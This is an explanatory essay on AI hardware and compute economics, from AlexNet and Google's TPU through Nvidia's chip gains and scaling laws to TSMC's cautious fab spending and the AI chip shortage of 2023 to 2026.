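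OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates how much computation training AlexNet took. Each graphics card had a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumed it ran at a third of that. Two cards running for 5.5 days would therefore do about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. Counting the operations in the network directly gives 0.0054. An Nvidia H100, the company's main AI chip of 2022, could do the same computation in about 25 minutes, also running at a third of its top speed.

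AlexNet persuaded many researchers to buy GPUs, although earlier neural networks had also run on them. In 2012, Google had used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. Those figures seem to describe one server, and the team reported using three. That would make twelve GPUs, still far fewer than Google's 16,000 cores.

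### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing special chips for their data centres in 2006. They decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognised speech would double the computing load on Google's data centres. Google started an urgent project to design a chip for inference, the use of a network after training, and kept buying GPUs for training. The engineers designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), had it manufactured and began using it within 15 months.

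The largest part of its arithmetic hardware is a grid of 256 by 256 cells, which *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes as a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs enter from the left and move right, one cell per clock tick, while running totals move down. A two-by-two grid shows how this works. Suppose the top row holds the weights 2 and 1, the bottom row holds 4 and 3, and the inputs are 3 for the top row and 5 for the bottom row, with the 5 entering one tick later.

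| Tick | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | | | |
| 2 | | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 | |
| 3 | | | | 3 + 5 × 3 = 18 |

The answers, 26 and 18, come out at the bottom. The next pair of inputs follows one tick behind the first, so once the grid is full, every cell works on every tick. The real TPU uses each input in 256 multiplications after reading it from memory once, and it doesn't send the running totals back to memory between additions.

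The design's purpose is to avoid those reads. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), gave typical figures for energy use in an older 45nm process: multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 0.2 picojoules, reading a 32-bit word from a small memory on the chip takes 5, and reading one from separate memory chips takes 640.

Each of the grid's 65,536 cells does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, for a total of 92 trillion operations a second. Google compared the TPU with the Intel processor and the Nvidia K80 GPU in the same data centres, using six neural networks that made up 95 percent of the TPU's workload.

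| Type of network | Multiply-adds per byte of weights read | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, first | 200 | 41 | 17 |
| Fully connected, second | 168 | 19 | 60 |
| Recurrent, first | 64 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Recurrent, second | 96 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, first | 2,888 | 40 | 25 |
| Convolutional, second | 1,750 | 71 | 26 |

The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU, with each network weighted by how much Google used it. Part of the advantage came from limits on response time. Because users were waiting, one application had to answer within 7 milliseconds 99 percent of the time. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37 percent of its best throughput, compared with 80 percent for the TPU.

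The chip's own designers made these measurements, and some of their choices favoured it. For example, they ran the Intel processor in floating point, although 8-bit integers made it about 3.5 times as fast on the one network they tried. In a 2018 article, Jouppi and colleagues reported that the TPU had 34 times the CPU's performance per watt for whole servers, and 83 times excluding the host server's power. If all six networks sped up by 3.5 times on the CPU, the larger figure would fall to about 24. The K80 was a fair match in 2015 but an old design by the time Google published the comparison in 2017. Both the K80 and the TPU are 28nm chips, so a newer manufacturing process can't explain the TPU's lead over the GPU.

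Google designed its later TPUs for training as well as inference, and connected them in groups called pods.

| | v2 (2017) | v3 (2018) | v4 (2021) | v7 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit operations per chip (trillions a second) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 900 | 1,228 | 7,370 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 9,216 |
| Operations per pod (quadrillions a second) | 12 | 126 | 1,126 | 21,200 |

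Between v2 and v4 of Google's TPU, the chip became six times as fast, while its memory bandwidth only doubled. The pod grew to 16 times as many chips, so most of the growth in the pod's computing power came from adding chips.

### Research ideas that suit the hardware

The recurrent networks in Google's test gained least from the TPU. They do little arithmetic for each weight they read, so the chip's grid of multipliers was often idle while data loaded from memory. A researcher choosing between designs in 2016 would have had a practical reason to prefer the other kinds of network, regardless of their scientific merits.

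Hooker calls this a hardware lottery: an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the main training method, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. Some engineers built special machines for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market they could not afford to keep improving them. Spending by gamers eventually funded suitable chips, which Hooker calls a fluke.

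Hooker worries that specialised chips now make it harder for new ideas to gain attention. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers optimised for networks that already had commercial uses.

This is hard to test, as Hooker admits, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, fits the argument well. It replaced recurrence with operations that can process all the words of a training text at once, and it became the basis of nearly all large language models. But it might have succeeded on other hardware too, and its original training run took only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet's.

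### A thousandfold gain in ten years

Nvidia also redesigned its chips around neural networks. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a company conference that "there's a new law going on", with faster progress than Moore's law describes. According to *There's a new law going on*, a history of the phrase, the magazine IEEE Spectrum soon named it Huang's law. Dally later documented how much single chips had improved at inference.

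| Chip | Process | Trillion operations a second | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K20X (2012) | 28nm | 3.94 | 32-bit |
| M40 (2015) | 28nm | 6.84 | 32-bit |
| P100 (2016) | 16nm | 21.2 | 16-bit |
| V100 (2017) | 12nm | 125 | 16-bit, matrix instructions |
| Q8000 (2018) | 12nm | 261 | 8-bit, matrix instructions |
| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 1,248 | 8-bit, sparsity |
| H100 (2022) | 5nm | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparsity |

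Dally attributed a factor of about 16 in the gain to number formats. The energy needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits (StatNano 2023, reprinting IEEE Spectrum's report of the talk). Going from 32 bits to 8 therefore cuts that energy by a factor of 4², or 16.

Complex instructions contributed a gain of about 12.5-fold. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses around 30 picojoules, however much arithmetic it triggers. The arithmetic in a simple multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, less than 5 percent of the total. In an instruction that multiplies small matrices, the arithmetic uses 160 picojoules, or 84 percent of the total.

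Better manufacturing, from 28nm to 5nm, contributed a factor of about 2.5. The last factor of two came from sparsity. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip two weights in every group of four.

The four factors multiply to 1,000 (16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2), and the measured ratio is 1,015 (4,000 / 3.94). The match is so close that Dally probably rounded the factors to fit the total, so it doesn't confirm each one separately.

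The H100's operations are not the same as the K20X's. Less precise number formats and sparsity, which skips some of the work, account for a factor of 32 in the gain. The remaining factor of 31 over ten years is a doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Training usually needed more precision than inference, and in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was at 32 bits.

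Using fewer bits per number seems a legitimate way to raise performance, because customers want answers and Google's 8-bit networks were as accurate as the originals. But the method has a limit, since Nvidia's next generation went down to 4 bits and a number needs at least one.

How much fabs contributed is harder to determine than Dally's factor of 2.5 suggests. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, 11 times as many. Designers needed that space for the extra multipliers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second according to Nvidia's specifications, only 17 times as many as the K20X, and more transistors could explain most of that. Dally's 2.5 probably measures energy per operation. As a rough check, the first TPU, made at 28nm, did 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, and the H100 does about 2.9 trillion without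 sparsity, 2.3 times as many.

Designers deserve credit for finding arithmetic that neural networks could do with few resources, and the TPU shows that they could make large gains without a new manufacturing process. Fabs supplied the room on the chip to do that arithmetic on a large scale. Dally works for a company that designs chips and buys its manufacturing, so his breakdown naturally emphasises design. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, he also said that demand from AI had been "setting the pace for us in the hardware industry".

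Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the record to a 5,000-fold gain in performance per chip over 12 years. The new factors included 4-bit numbers and a doubling of die size, since Nvidia's B200 joins two large dies. Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold, so each chip used about four times as much power.

### Whether Moore's law was ending

Many chip designers believed by then that Moore's law was ending, and Dally's small factor for manufacturing was consistent with that. Jouppi and colleagues said in a 2018 article that the law was ending. An Intel server processor had 2.3 billion transistors in 2010 and its 2016 successor had 7.2 billion, whereas doubling every two years would have given 18.4 billion. DRAM had slowed even more, taking five years to go from 8-gigabit to 16-gigabit chips.

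People who disagreed about whether Moore's law had ended often had a commercial interest in the answer. In September 2022 Huang said that Moore's law was dead while defending the prices of new graphics cards. A few days later Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, who was raising money for fabs, said that it was alive.

They were partly talking about different things. Single-core speed had nearly stopped improving, and cost per transistor was falling much more slowly than before, but transistor counts were still rising. They grew from 7.1 billion to 80 billion in ten years, doubling about every 2.9 years, partly because the die was larger. "Slower and more expensive" describes this better than "dead". The shared timetable had weakened too. The industry published the last edition of its international roadmap in 2016, and GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7nm in 2018, which left only TSMC,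 Samsung and Intel at the leading edge.

### Buying compute as a research strategy

AI developers had meanwhile increased the computing power they used for training much faster than any chip improved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase over the same period.

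Better chips explain only a little of this growth. A V100 was about 80 times as fast as one of AlexNet's cards. More chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of nearly 4,000. OpenAI gave the same explanation: researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most large results came from one to eight GPUs until 2014, and from 10 to 100 over the next two years. OpenAI thought that the biggest runs of 2018 used hardware costing a few million dollars. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so spending on training runs could still grow a great deal. OpenAI was about to spend heavily on compute itself.

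Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued. If compute grows tenfold a year and its price halves every two years, spending grows about sevenfold a year, and a $5 million training run becomes a $1 trillion one in just over six years. Growth slowed, and Dally put it at 3.8-fold a year over the 12 years to 2024, a doubling about every six months.

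OpenAI's trend showed that labs were buying more compute, but not how much it improved their models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published measurements of that improvement. They trained many language models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With model size and data chosen well, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times by about 29 percent.

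Those returns diminish quickly but predictably, so a lab could train small models and extrapolate from them to estimate the result of a large run before paying for it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of computing to train, over 600,000 times as much as AlexNet. A thousand V100s running at a third of their top speed would need about three months for that. Labs could use the law to predict a larger model's loss, but not which useful skills it would have.

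Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it is trained on), so a lab with ten times the compute should use 3.2 times as many of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests.

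The correction changed how labs divided their compute but gave them no reason to buy less. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months AI companies wanted more accelerators than Nvidia could supply.

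## 2023 to 2025: Why chipmakers built less than AI companies asked for

When ChatGPT came out, TSMC had just cut its budget for new fabs and machines. Like other chipmakers, it had expanded for a surge in demand that turned out to be temporary, and for much of the first year of the AI boom it had capacity it couldn't fill.

### From shortage to glut, 2020 to 2023

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips. People stuck at home bought laptops and phones, so foundries sold the free capacity to companies that made chips for those devices. Car sales recovered within months, but carmakers had to wait for capacity, and in 2021 several stopped assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. Many buyers began ordering more than they needed. If a foundry is likely to fill only two-thirds of each order, a buyer who wants 100 wafers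 has a reason to ask for 150.

In April 2021 TSMC announced that it would spend $100 billion over three years, and it spent about $97 billion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from January 2026, attributes the increase in spending to the pandemic shortages and a belief in 5G. By the time much of the new equipment was in place, phone and laptop sales were falling and customers were using up the chips they had stockpiled. In October 2022 TSMC cut that year's investment budget by at least 10 percent and predicted a downturn for 2023, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC plans capital expenditure of $32-36 bn for 2023*.

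In the downturn of 2023, TSMC shipped 12.0 million wafers, 21 percent fewer than the year before. Its charge for depreciation and amortisation, which spreads the cost of past investment over several years, rose by 22 percent, so the charge per wafer went from about $960 to $1,420. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 59.6 to 54.4 percent. The company gave idle capacity and the expensive start of 3nm production as the main reasons.

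TSMC still made a large profit. Dylan Patel said in an early 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that the memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data about the chip supply chain. About 60 percent of its business comes from industry and 40 percent from hedge funds, so it profits when people worry about shortages.

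### ChatGPT and the packaging shortage

Nvidia's data-centre sales rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024. TSMC made nearly all the chips in those products, yet its revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, was flat in 2023.

One reason is that Nvidia earned so much from each wafer. About 60 H100 logic dies fit on a wafer. If 45 of them work and each finished accelerator sells for $25,000, one wafer yields more than $1.1 million in sales, while TSMC would have charged roughly $17,500 for it. Nvidia could therefore multiply its sales without using much of TSMC's output, and TSMC had spare capacity because phone and PC makers were buying less.

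TSMC did not have enough advanced packaging capacity. Before 2023 only a few expensive products used CoWoS, its method of joining logic and memory, so TSMC had no CoWoS lines for phone or PC chips that it could reassign to AI chips. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then its chairman, said that TSMC could meet only about 80 percent of its customers' needs for CoWoS, and that the shortage should ease in about a year and a half.

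Liu was too optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that a year and a half later, the four big AI chip designers were still using 99 percent of the supply. In October 2025 C.C. Wei, by then both chairman and chief executive of TSMC, told analysts that AI capacity was "very tight" in both chipmaking and packaging (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). TSMC had expanded packaging quickly, but demand had grown faster than the company had planned for.

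Packaging lines are much cheaper than leading-edge fabs. TSMC set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2025 budget for packaging, testing, mask making and other items, and about 70 percent for advanced manufacturing processes. It could therefore add a lot of packaging capacity even in years when its total spending fell.

The packaging shortage probably also made logic fabs look less urgent than they were, because more wafers would not have meant more accelerators while packaging was short. But TSMC would have had to start a fab in 2023 to have it ready for 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) write in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, that 3nm wafers had become a main constraint by 2026 and that surging AI demand caught TSMC "flat-footed".

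### Thirty-six fabs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted far more capacity than TSMC was planning. In late 2023 he began seeking support from investors in the United Arab Emirates, chipmakers in Asia and officials in Washington for a plan to build new chip factories and data centres around the world. The fullest account is Oman Observer's *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article that relied on nine anonymous sources close to the talks.

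Altman told executives at TSMC's headquarters that his plan would cost $7 trillion, take many years and include 36 semiconductor plants as well as data centres, according to two people briefed on the conversation who spoke to The New York Times. One of them said TSMC's executives found this so absurd that they started calling him a "podcasting bro". OpenAI said it had never considered multitrillion-dollar projects of its own and was exploring something in the hundreds of billions.

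According to the article, a chipmaking plant can cost as much as $43 billion. At that price, 36 of them would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion must have been for other things, such as data centres and power. Even $1.5 trillion was about 50 times what TSMC spent on all its plants and machines in 2023. Altman wanted the Emirates to pay for the plants, which would have reduced the cost to TSMC. But OpenAI, whose needs the plants were meant to serve, had sales of a little over $3 billion a year and was spending about $7 billion a year.

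The requests soon seemed less outlandish. In the spring of 2024 a Japanese official laughed when OpenAI said it was looking for 5 gigawatts of electricity. That was about as much as Microsoft's whole Azure cloud used at the end of 2023, according to The Information. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a plan with Nvidia for data centres that would use up to 10 gigawatts, and Fortune (2025) put the projects already under way at 17 gigawatts. These were still plans, and Patel estimates that OpenAI had about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier.

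### What TSMC spent

TSMC's capital spending, the money it puts into fabs and machines, shows how much of this demand it was preparing for. The table's figures come from Finboard's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd (TSM) Cash flow*, which converts them from Taiwan dollars, so they differ from TSMC's own US dollar figures by up to about a billion dollars.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) | Change | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Spending as share of that cash |
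| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 18.1 | +17% | 29.3 | 62% |
| 2021 | 30.3 | +67% | 40.1 | 75% |
| 2022 | 35.2 | +16% | 52.4 | 67% |
| 2023 | 31.0 | −12% | 40.6 | 76% |
| 2024 | 29.2 | −6% | 55.7 | 52% |
| 2025 | 40.6 | +39% | 72.5 | 56% |

TSMC's capital spending fell for two years after ChatGPT's release and passed its 2022 peak only in 2025. In January 2023 TSMC budgeted $32 billion to $36 billion for the year but spent less than the bottom of that range. Its spending dropped every quarter, from $9.9 billion in the first to $5.2 billion in the last. In January 2024, more than a year into the AI boom, TSMC budgeted only $28 billion to $32 billion.

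A lack of money can't explain why TSMC didn't build more. Its cash from operations rose 37 percent in 2024 while its capital spending fell, and by September 2025 it had about $90 billion in cash and securities. TSMC was still expanding, since $30 billion a year was twice what it had spent in 2019, but at a pace it had chosen before most people had heard of large language models.

On TSMC's October 2025 call with analysts, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said that the company's revenue had grown 50 percent since its 2022 peak while its capital spending had grown only about 10 percent. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, answered that revenue should outpace spending "if we do our job right", and that at a company of TSMC's size, spending was unlikely to jump in any one year. Shareholders like spending to grow more slowly than revenue because it leaves more cash for them. Three months later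 TSMC announced a 2026 budget of $52 billion to $56 billion. That was about a third more than its 2025 spending, which Capital Brief's *TSMC to spend up to USD56b in 2026 as AI demand booms* puts at $40.9 billion.

Stratechery blames the flat spending of those years for the shortage that followed and calls TSMC a brake on the AI build-out. The timing fits, since any additional fabs TSMC had started in 2023 and 2024 would have begun to reach full output in about 2026.

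### The cost of guessing wrong

Whether TSMC made a mistake in those years depends partly on what it stood to lose. Operations researchers use the newsvendor rule for such decisions, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Cu is the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and Co is the loss on each unit left over.

Suppose a foundry is considering one more unit of capacity. If demand turns out to exceed what it has already built, the extra unit earns Cu. If not, the unit stands idle and costs Co. The foundry should keep adding units until the expected gain from the next one equals the expected loss, which happens when

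probability that capacity covers demand = Cu / (Cu + Co)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. All three companies forecast that demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 wafers.

| | Cu | Co | Percentile of demand to plan for | Wafers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | 3 | 1 | 75th | 175,000 |
| Foundry | 0.5 | 1 | 33rd | 133,000 |
| Foundry with a deposit that halves its loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50th | 150,000 |

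The foundry builds 24 percent less than the designer wants, even though both companies have the same demand forecast. A deposit closes 40 percent of the gap. The gap would also shrink, to about 5 percent, if both companies knew that demand would be between 140,000 and 160,000 wafers.

The designer's numbers are close to Nvidia's. In 2024 Nvidia's gross margin was around 75 percent, so $100 of chips cost it about $25 to produce. It loses about $75 of profit if it can't supply those chips and about $25 if it can't sell them, a ratio of three to one. The foundry's numbers imply that TSMC should be more cautious than its accounts suggest. If all production costs are sunk, the percentile in the rule equals the gross margin, and TSMC's was 54 percent even in a bad year.

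TSMC's true figure may be lower. A designer that TSMC turns away usually has no other foundry to go to, so it waits, and TSMC makes the sale later. If TSMC eventually makes three in five of those sales, Cu falls to about half of Co, and TSMC is near the 33rd percentile after all. Excess capacity also raises Co by weakening a foundry's bargaining power over the price of every wafer, including those it would have sold anyway.

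A strong competitor would change this calculation, because TSMC would permanently lose the sales it turned away. Memory makers faced that risk during the 1993 to 1995 boom, and they built too much. Stratechery argues that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more. In 2023, neither was a real alternative for making Nvidia's best chips.

The rule is weak here because it treats the decision as a single bet. Newspapers are worthless the next day, but a fab lasts for many years, and one that opens too early will fill up later if demand keeps growing. If a foundry depreciates equipment over five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about a fifth of the price, while never needing it wastes the full price. So Co depends on how long the foundry thinks the growth will last. A foundry that was sure AI demand would keep growing would expect an idle fab to fill eventually,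 and would build more.

### Patel's account: less belief at each step

Patel attributes the shortfall to differing beliefs about whether AGI is coming. In the interview, Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic know they need an amount X of computing hardware, but Nvidia is less convinced, so it builds "X - 1". Each supplier further down the chain cuts its customer's number again, some by half. Patel doesn't define AGI, but seems to mean AI that can take over most of the work people do with computers.

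Small cuts compound along a supply chain. If each of four companies in a row prepares for 90 percent of what its customer asks for, the last one prepares for 66 percent of the original request. But companies that all shared one forecast could produce the same pattern just by following the newsvendor rule, so we can't tell from the shrinking numbers which explanation is right.

Patel's own stories include good evidence of how much a wrong forecast could cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects extremely powerful AI within a few years. Yet by Patel's account, Anthropic deliberately committed to less compute than it thought it might use, because paying for too much could have bankrupted it. OpenAI signed much larger deals. Both companies expected AGI, but they differed in how much risk they would accept.

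TSMC's treatment of Amazon is similar. Amazon designs an ordinary processor, Graviton, and an AI accelerator, Trainium, and TSMC makes both on 3nm. Patel says TSMC is much keener to provide wafers for Graviton because it considers that business more stable. A company that fears idle fabs would prefer steady orders to fast-growing ones that might stop.

On the other hand, TSMC's forecasts were far too low. In July 2023 Wei told investors that processors for AI servers brought in about 6 percent of TSMC's revenue. He expected that business to grow by close to 50 percent a year for five years and reach the low teens as a percentage of revenue. The share reached the mid-teens in 2024. Revenue from AI accelerators more than tripled that year, so anyone planning for 50 percent growth would have had less than half the capacity needed. That error is much larger than the 24 percent gap in the newsvendor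 example.

Wei's forecast also gave TSMC little reason to build more. Growth of 50 percent in a business that makes up 6 percent of revenue adds only 3 percent to the total, and the 8 percent fall in smartphone revenue in 2023 cancelled that out.

Memory makers were slow to see the demand too. Patel says SemiAnalysis began warning of a memory shortage in 2024, when AI companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it is working on, so longer reasoning takes up more memory. According to Patel, the added demand took about a year to affect memory prices, and the makers waited another three to six months before building fabs.

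Poor forecasts probably explain more of the shortfall in 2023 and 2024 than the cost of error does. By October 2025, however, TSMC did expect fast growth, and Wei was calling the demand figures "insane". Huang was still promising that spending would not jump, and the company seems to have held back mainly because it feared building too much.

A foundry with no opinion about AGI could have predicted 2024 much better just by assuming that Nvidia's sales would keep growing as they had in late 2023. Patel himself points out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, ordered earlier than almost anyone even though he doesn't believe that AI will fully automate software work.

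Suppliers also have reason to plan for less than their customers ask for because customers exaggerate their needs. Patel says that Apple has traditionally ordered about 10 percent more from TSMC than it expected to need, then cut back during the year. TSMC had also just been through a shortage in which buyers inflated their orders and a glut in which they cut them, so when Altman asked for 36 fabs, its executives had recently seen the risk of taking such requests literally.

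In October 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that the company used to judge demand only by talking to its customers and doing its own internal study. It now also met its customers' customers, such as the companies that run search engines and social media, to see how they were using AI. He still found it "very hard to make right forecast at this moment". A hyperscaler that wants more chips is unlikely to tell TSMC that demand is weak, which limits how much TSMC can learn from these meetings.

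Patel has seen a lot of order data, but he is inferring what executives at TSMC or Nvidia believe about AGI. His firm also sells forecasts to suppliers, so it benefits from the idea that they don't understand AI. He says nearly all his clients tell him his numbers are too high. If that is true, disbelief was common, although some of those clients may also have wanted him to lower his estimates of their rivals.

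### How Nvidia got its wafers and Google came late

Nvidia dealt with both of TSMC's worries. According to Patel, it told TSMC early how much capacity it wanted, signed orders that it could not cancel or return, and may have paid deposits. A buyer that must pay regardless has no reason to exaggerate, and its commitment reduces the foundry's loss if demand falls. In the newsvendor rule, Nvidia shifted part of Co from TSMC to itself.

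TSMC could also check whether Nvidia would be able to use the wafers. According to Patel, it asked circuit board makers whether they had enough capacity for Nvidia's products, and asked memory makers who had reserved their output. The answers supported Nvidia's forecast. The podcast's host recalls SemiAnalysis figures projecting that Nvidia will have more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3nm capacity by 2027.

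These commitments were risky. In the summer of 2022, when demand for graphics cards collapsed, Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion, mostly for inventory. The risk still made sense because Nvidia's margins are so high that it loses three times as much from having one chip too few as from having one left unsold.

Google had more cash than Nvidia, but it asked for capacity late. Patel says that in the third quarter of 2025 Google raised its TPU orders several times within about six weeks, so suddenly that it had to explain the requests to TSMC. Much of the increase was for Anthropic, which had agreed to buy about a million of the chips. The people running Anthropic's compute team had come from Google, and Patel says they saw how valuable TPUs were about to become before Google's executives did.

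Then new Google models, including Gemini 3, attracted many more users, and Google went back to TSMC for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out. It could perhaps find another 5 to 10 percent for 2026, but anything bigger would have to wait until 2027. Patel says Google has had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia's GPUs because it can't get enough of its own TPUs made, although they would suit it better.

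Patel says he pieced this account together from wafer orders and data-centre contracts, and neither Google nor TSMC has confirmed it. If it is roughly right, it is the best evidence for his emphasis on what firms believed about future demand. Google could easily have afforded to order too many TPUs, so the cost of doing so can't have stopped it. It had earned almost nothing from Gemini until the autumn of 2025, and it seems not to have foreseen the demand.

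Patel says that Amazon and Google both had trouble with chip designs, and that one chip was a couple of quarters late. A designer can hardly sign a binding order for a chip that isn't ready. During these delays, Nvidia kept asking for more capacity.

### Who is left with the idle fab

The best defence of TSMC's caution is that the companies asking for fabs would not have owned them. If demand for AI had stalled in 2025, an AI lab could have stopped signing new contracts and tried to renegotiate the old ones. A cloud company would have had too many accelerators, but it could have rented them out cheaply and used the buildings for something else. TSMC would have been left with leading-edge fabs that only a few customers could fill and years of depreciation still to come.

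Stratechery calls TSMC's behaviour extremely rational because nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital costs, which don't fall when customers leave. Wei told analysts in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He was about to spend a record sum and had reason to assure investors that he was being careful, but the accounts for 2023 show that he also had grounds for concern.

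There was also doubt about whether some customers could pay. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI signed contracts worth far more than it could pay for at the time. Patel recalls that suppliers refused to sign any more deals with it for about four months, and the share prices of Oracle and CoreWeave, two cloud companies building for it, fell sharply. OpenAI then raised $110 billion, and suppliers began signing again. A foundry that had built fabs in 2023 for OpenAI's expected needs would have been relying on a company with a small fraction of that money.

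Stratechery criticizes TSMC for shifting the risk to the hyperscalers, who lose sales whenever they can't get enough chips. In the autumn of 2025, executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors that they had more demand than computing capacity. They had a strong incentive to say this because they were defending enormous spending plans. But they also said that they were using new capacity as fast as they could install it, and that claim would have been hard to keep up for long if it were false.

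Overbuilding hurts a foundry more than a chip shortage hurts a large AI company. Microsoft can miss billions of dollars of revenue and remain one of the most profitable companies in the world. A foundry that builds for twice the demand it gets may take years to recover, and several memorychip firms that overbuilt never recovered.

If the hyperscalers wanted more fabs, they could take back some of the risk by paying for capacity in advance. Patel says Nvidia, Amazon and Google have started to do that. Altman's 2023 plan would also have let TSMC risk less of its own money, since the Emirates would have paid for the fabs, but Altman had not yet raised the money.

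## 2026: How TSMC and the memory makers chose to expand

TSMC began 2026 with a record budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it twice over the next nine months. Even then, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described demand as "far above our capability today to supply", as quoted in ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). The memory makers were also building, but they raised prices steeply while customers waited, which TSMC says it won't do.

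### A budget that kept rising

TSMC revised its plans on each quarterly call with analysts. The October figures are from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

| Call | Capital budget for 2026 | Expected growth in 2026 sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | $52–56 billion | close to 30% |
| April | near the top of that range | above 30% |
| July | $60–64 billion | slightly above 40% |
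| October | $60–64 billion | about 44% |

Wei had been nervous about committing so much. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said he had spent three or four months questioning all the big cloud companies. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns, and one said it was bringing more users to its social media. He also checked their finances and concluded that "they are very rich." The second finding is more solid because it rests on the companies' accounts, which show whether they can pay, whereas companies that want chips will naturally present their returns well.

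The year's budget could do little to relieve the 2026 shortage. Wei told the same analysts that it would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027. TSMC was spending to raise output in 2028 and 2029.

Wei said TSMC raised the budget in July because customers were asking for more and the machines had become more expensive. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, had warned in January that 2nm capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3nm capacity, and that the next node would cost more again. The midpoint of the budget rose by 15 percent, so the capacity it buys must have risen by less.

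*台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese account of the October call, puts third-quarter spending at $13.8 billion. That brings the nine-month total to $40.6 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. To reach its budget, TSMC would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter. The company could comfortably afford its spending. Over the nine months it spent about 54 percent of the cash its operations brought in, a slightly smaller share than in 2025 and far below the 76 percent of 2023. Its cash and securities grew from $98 billion to $126 billion.

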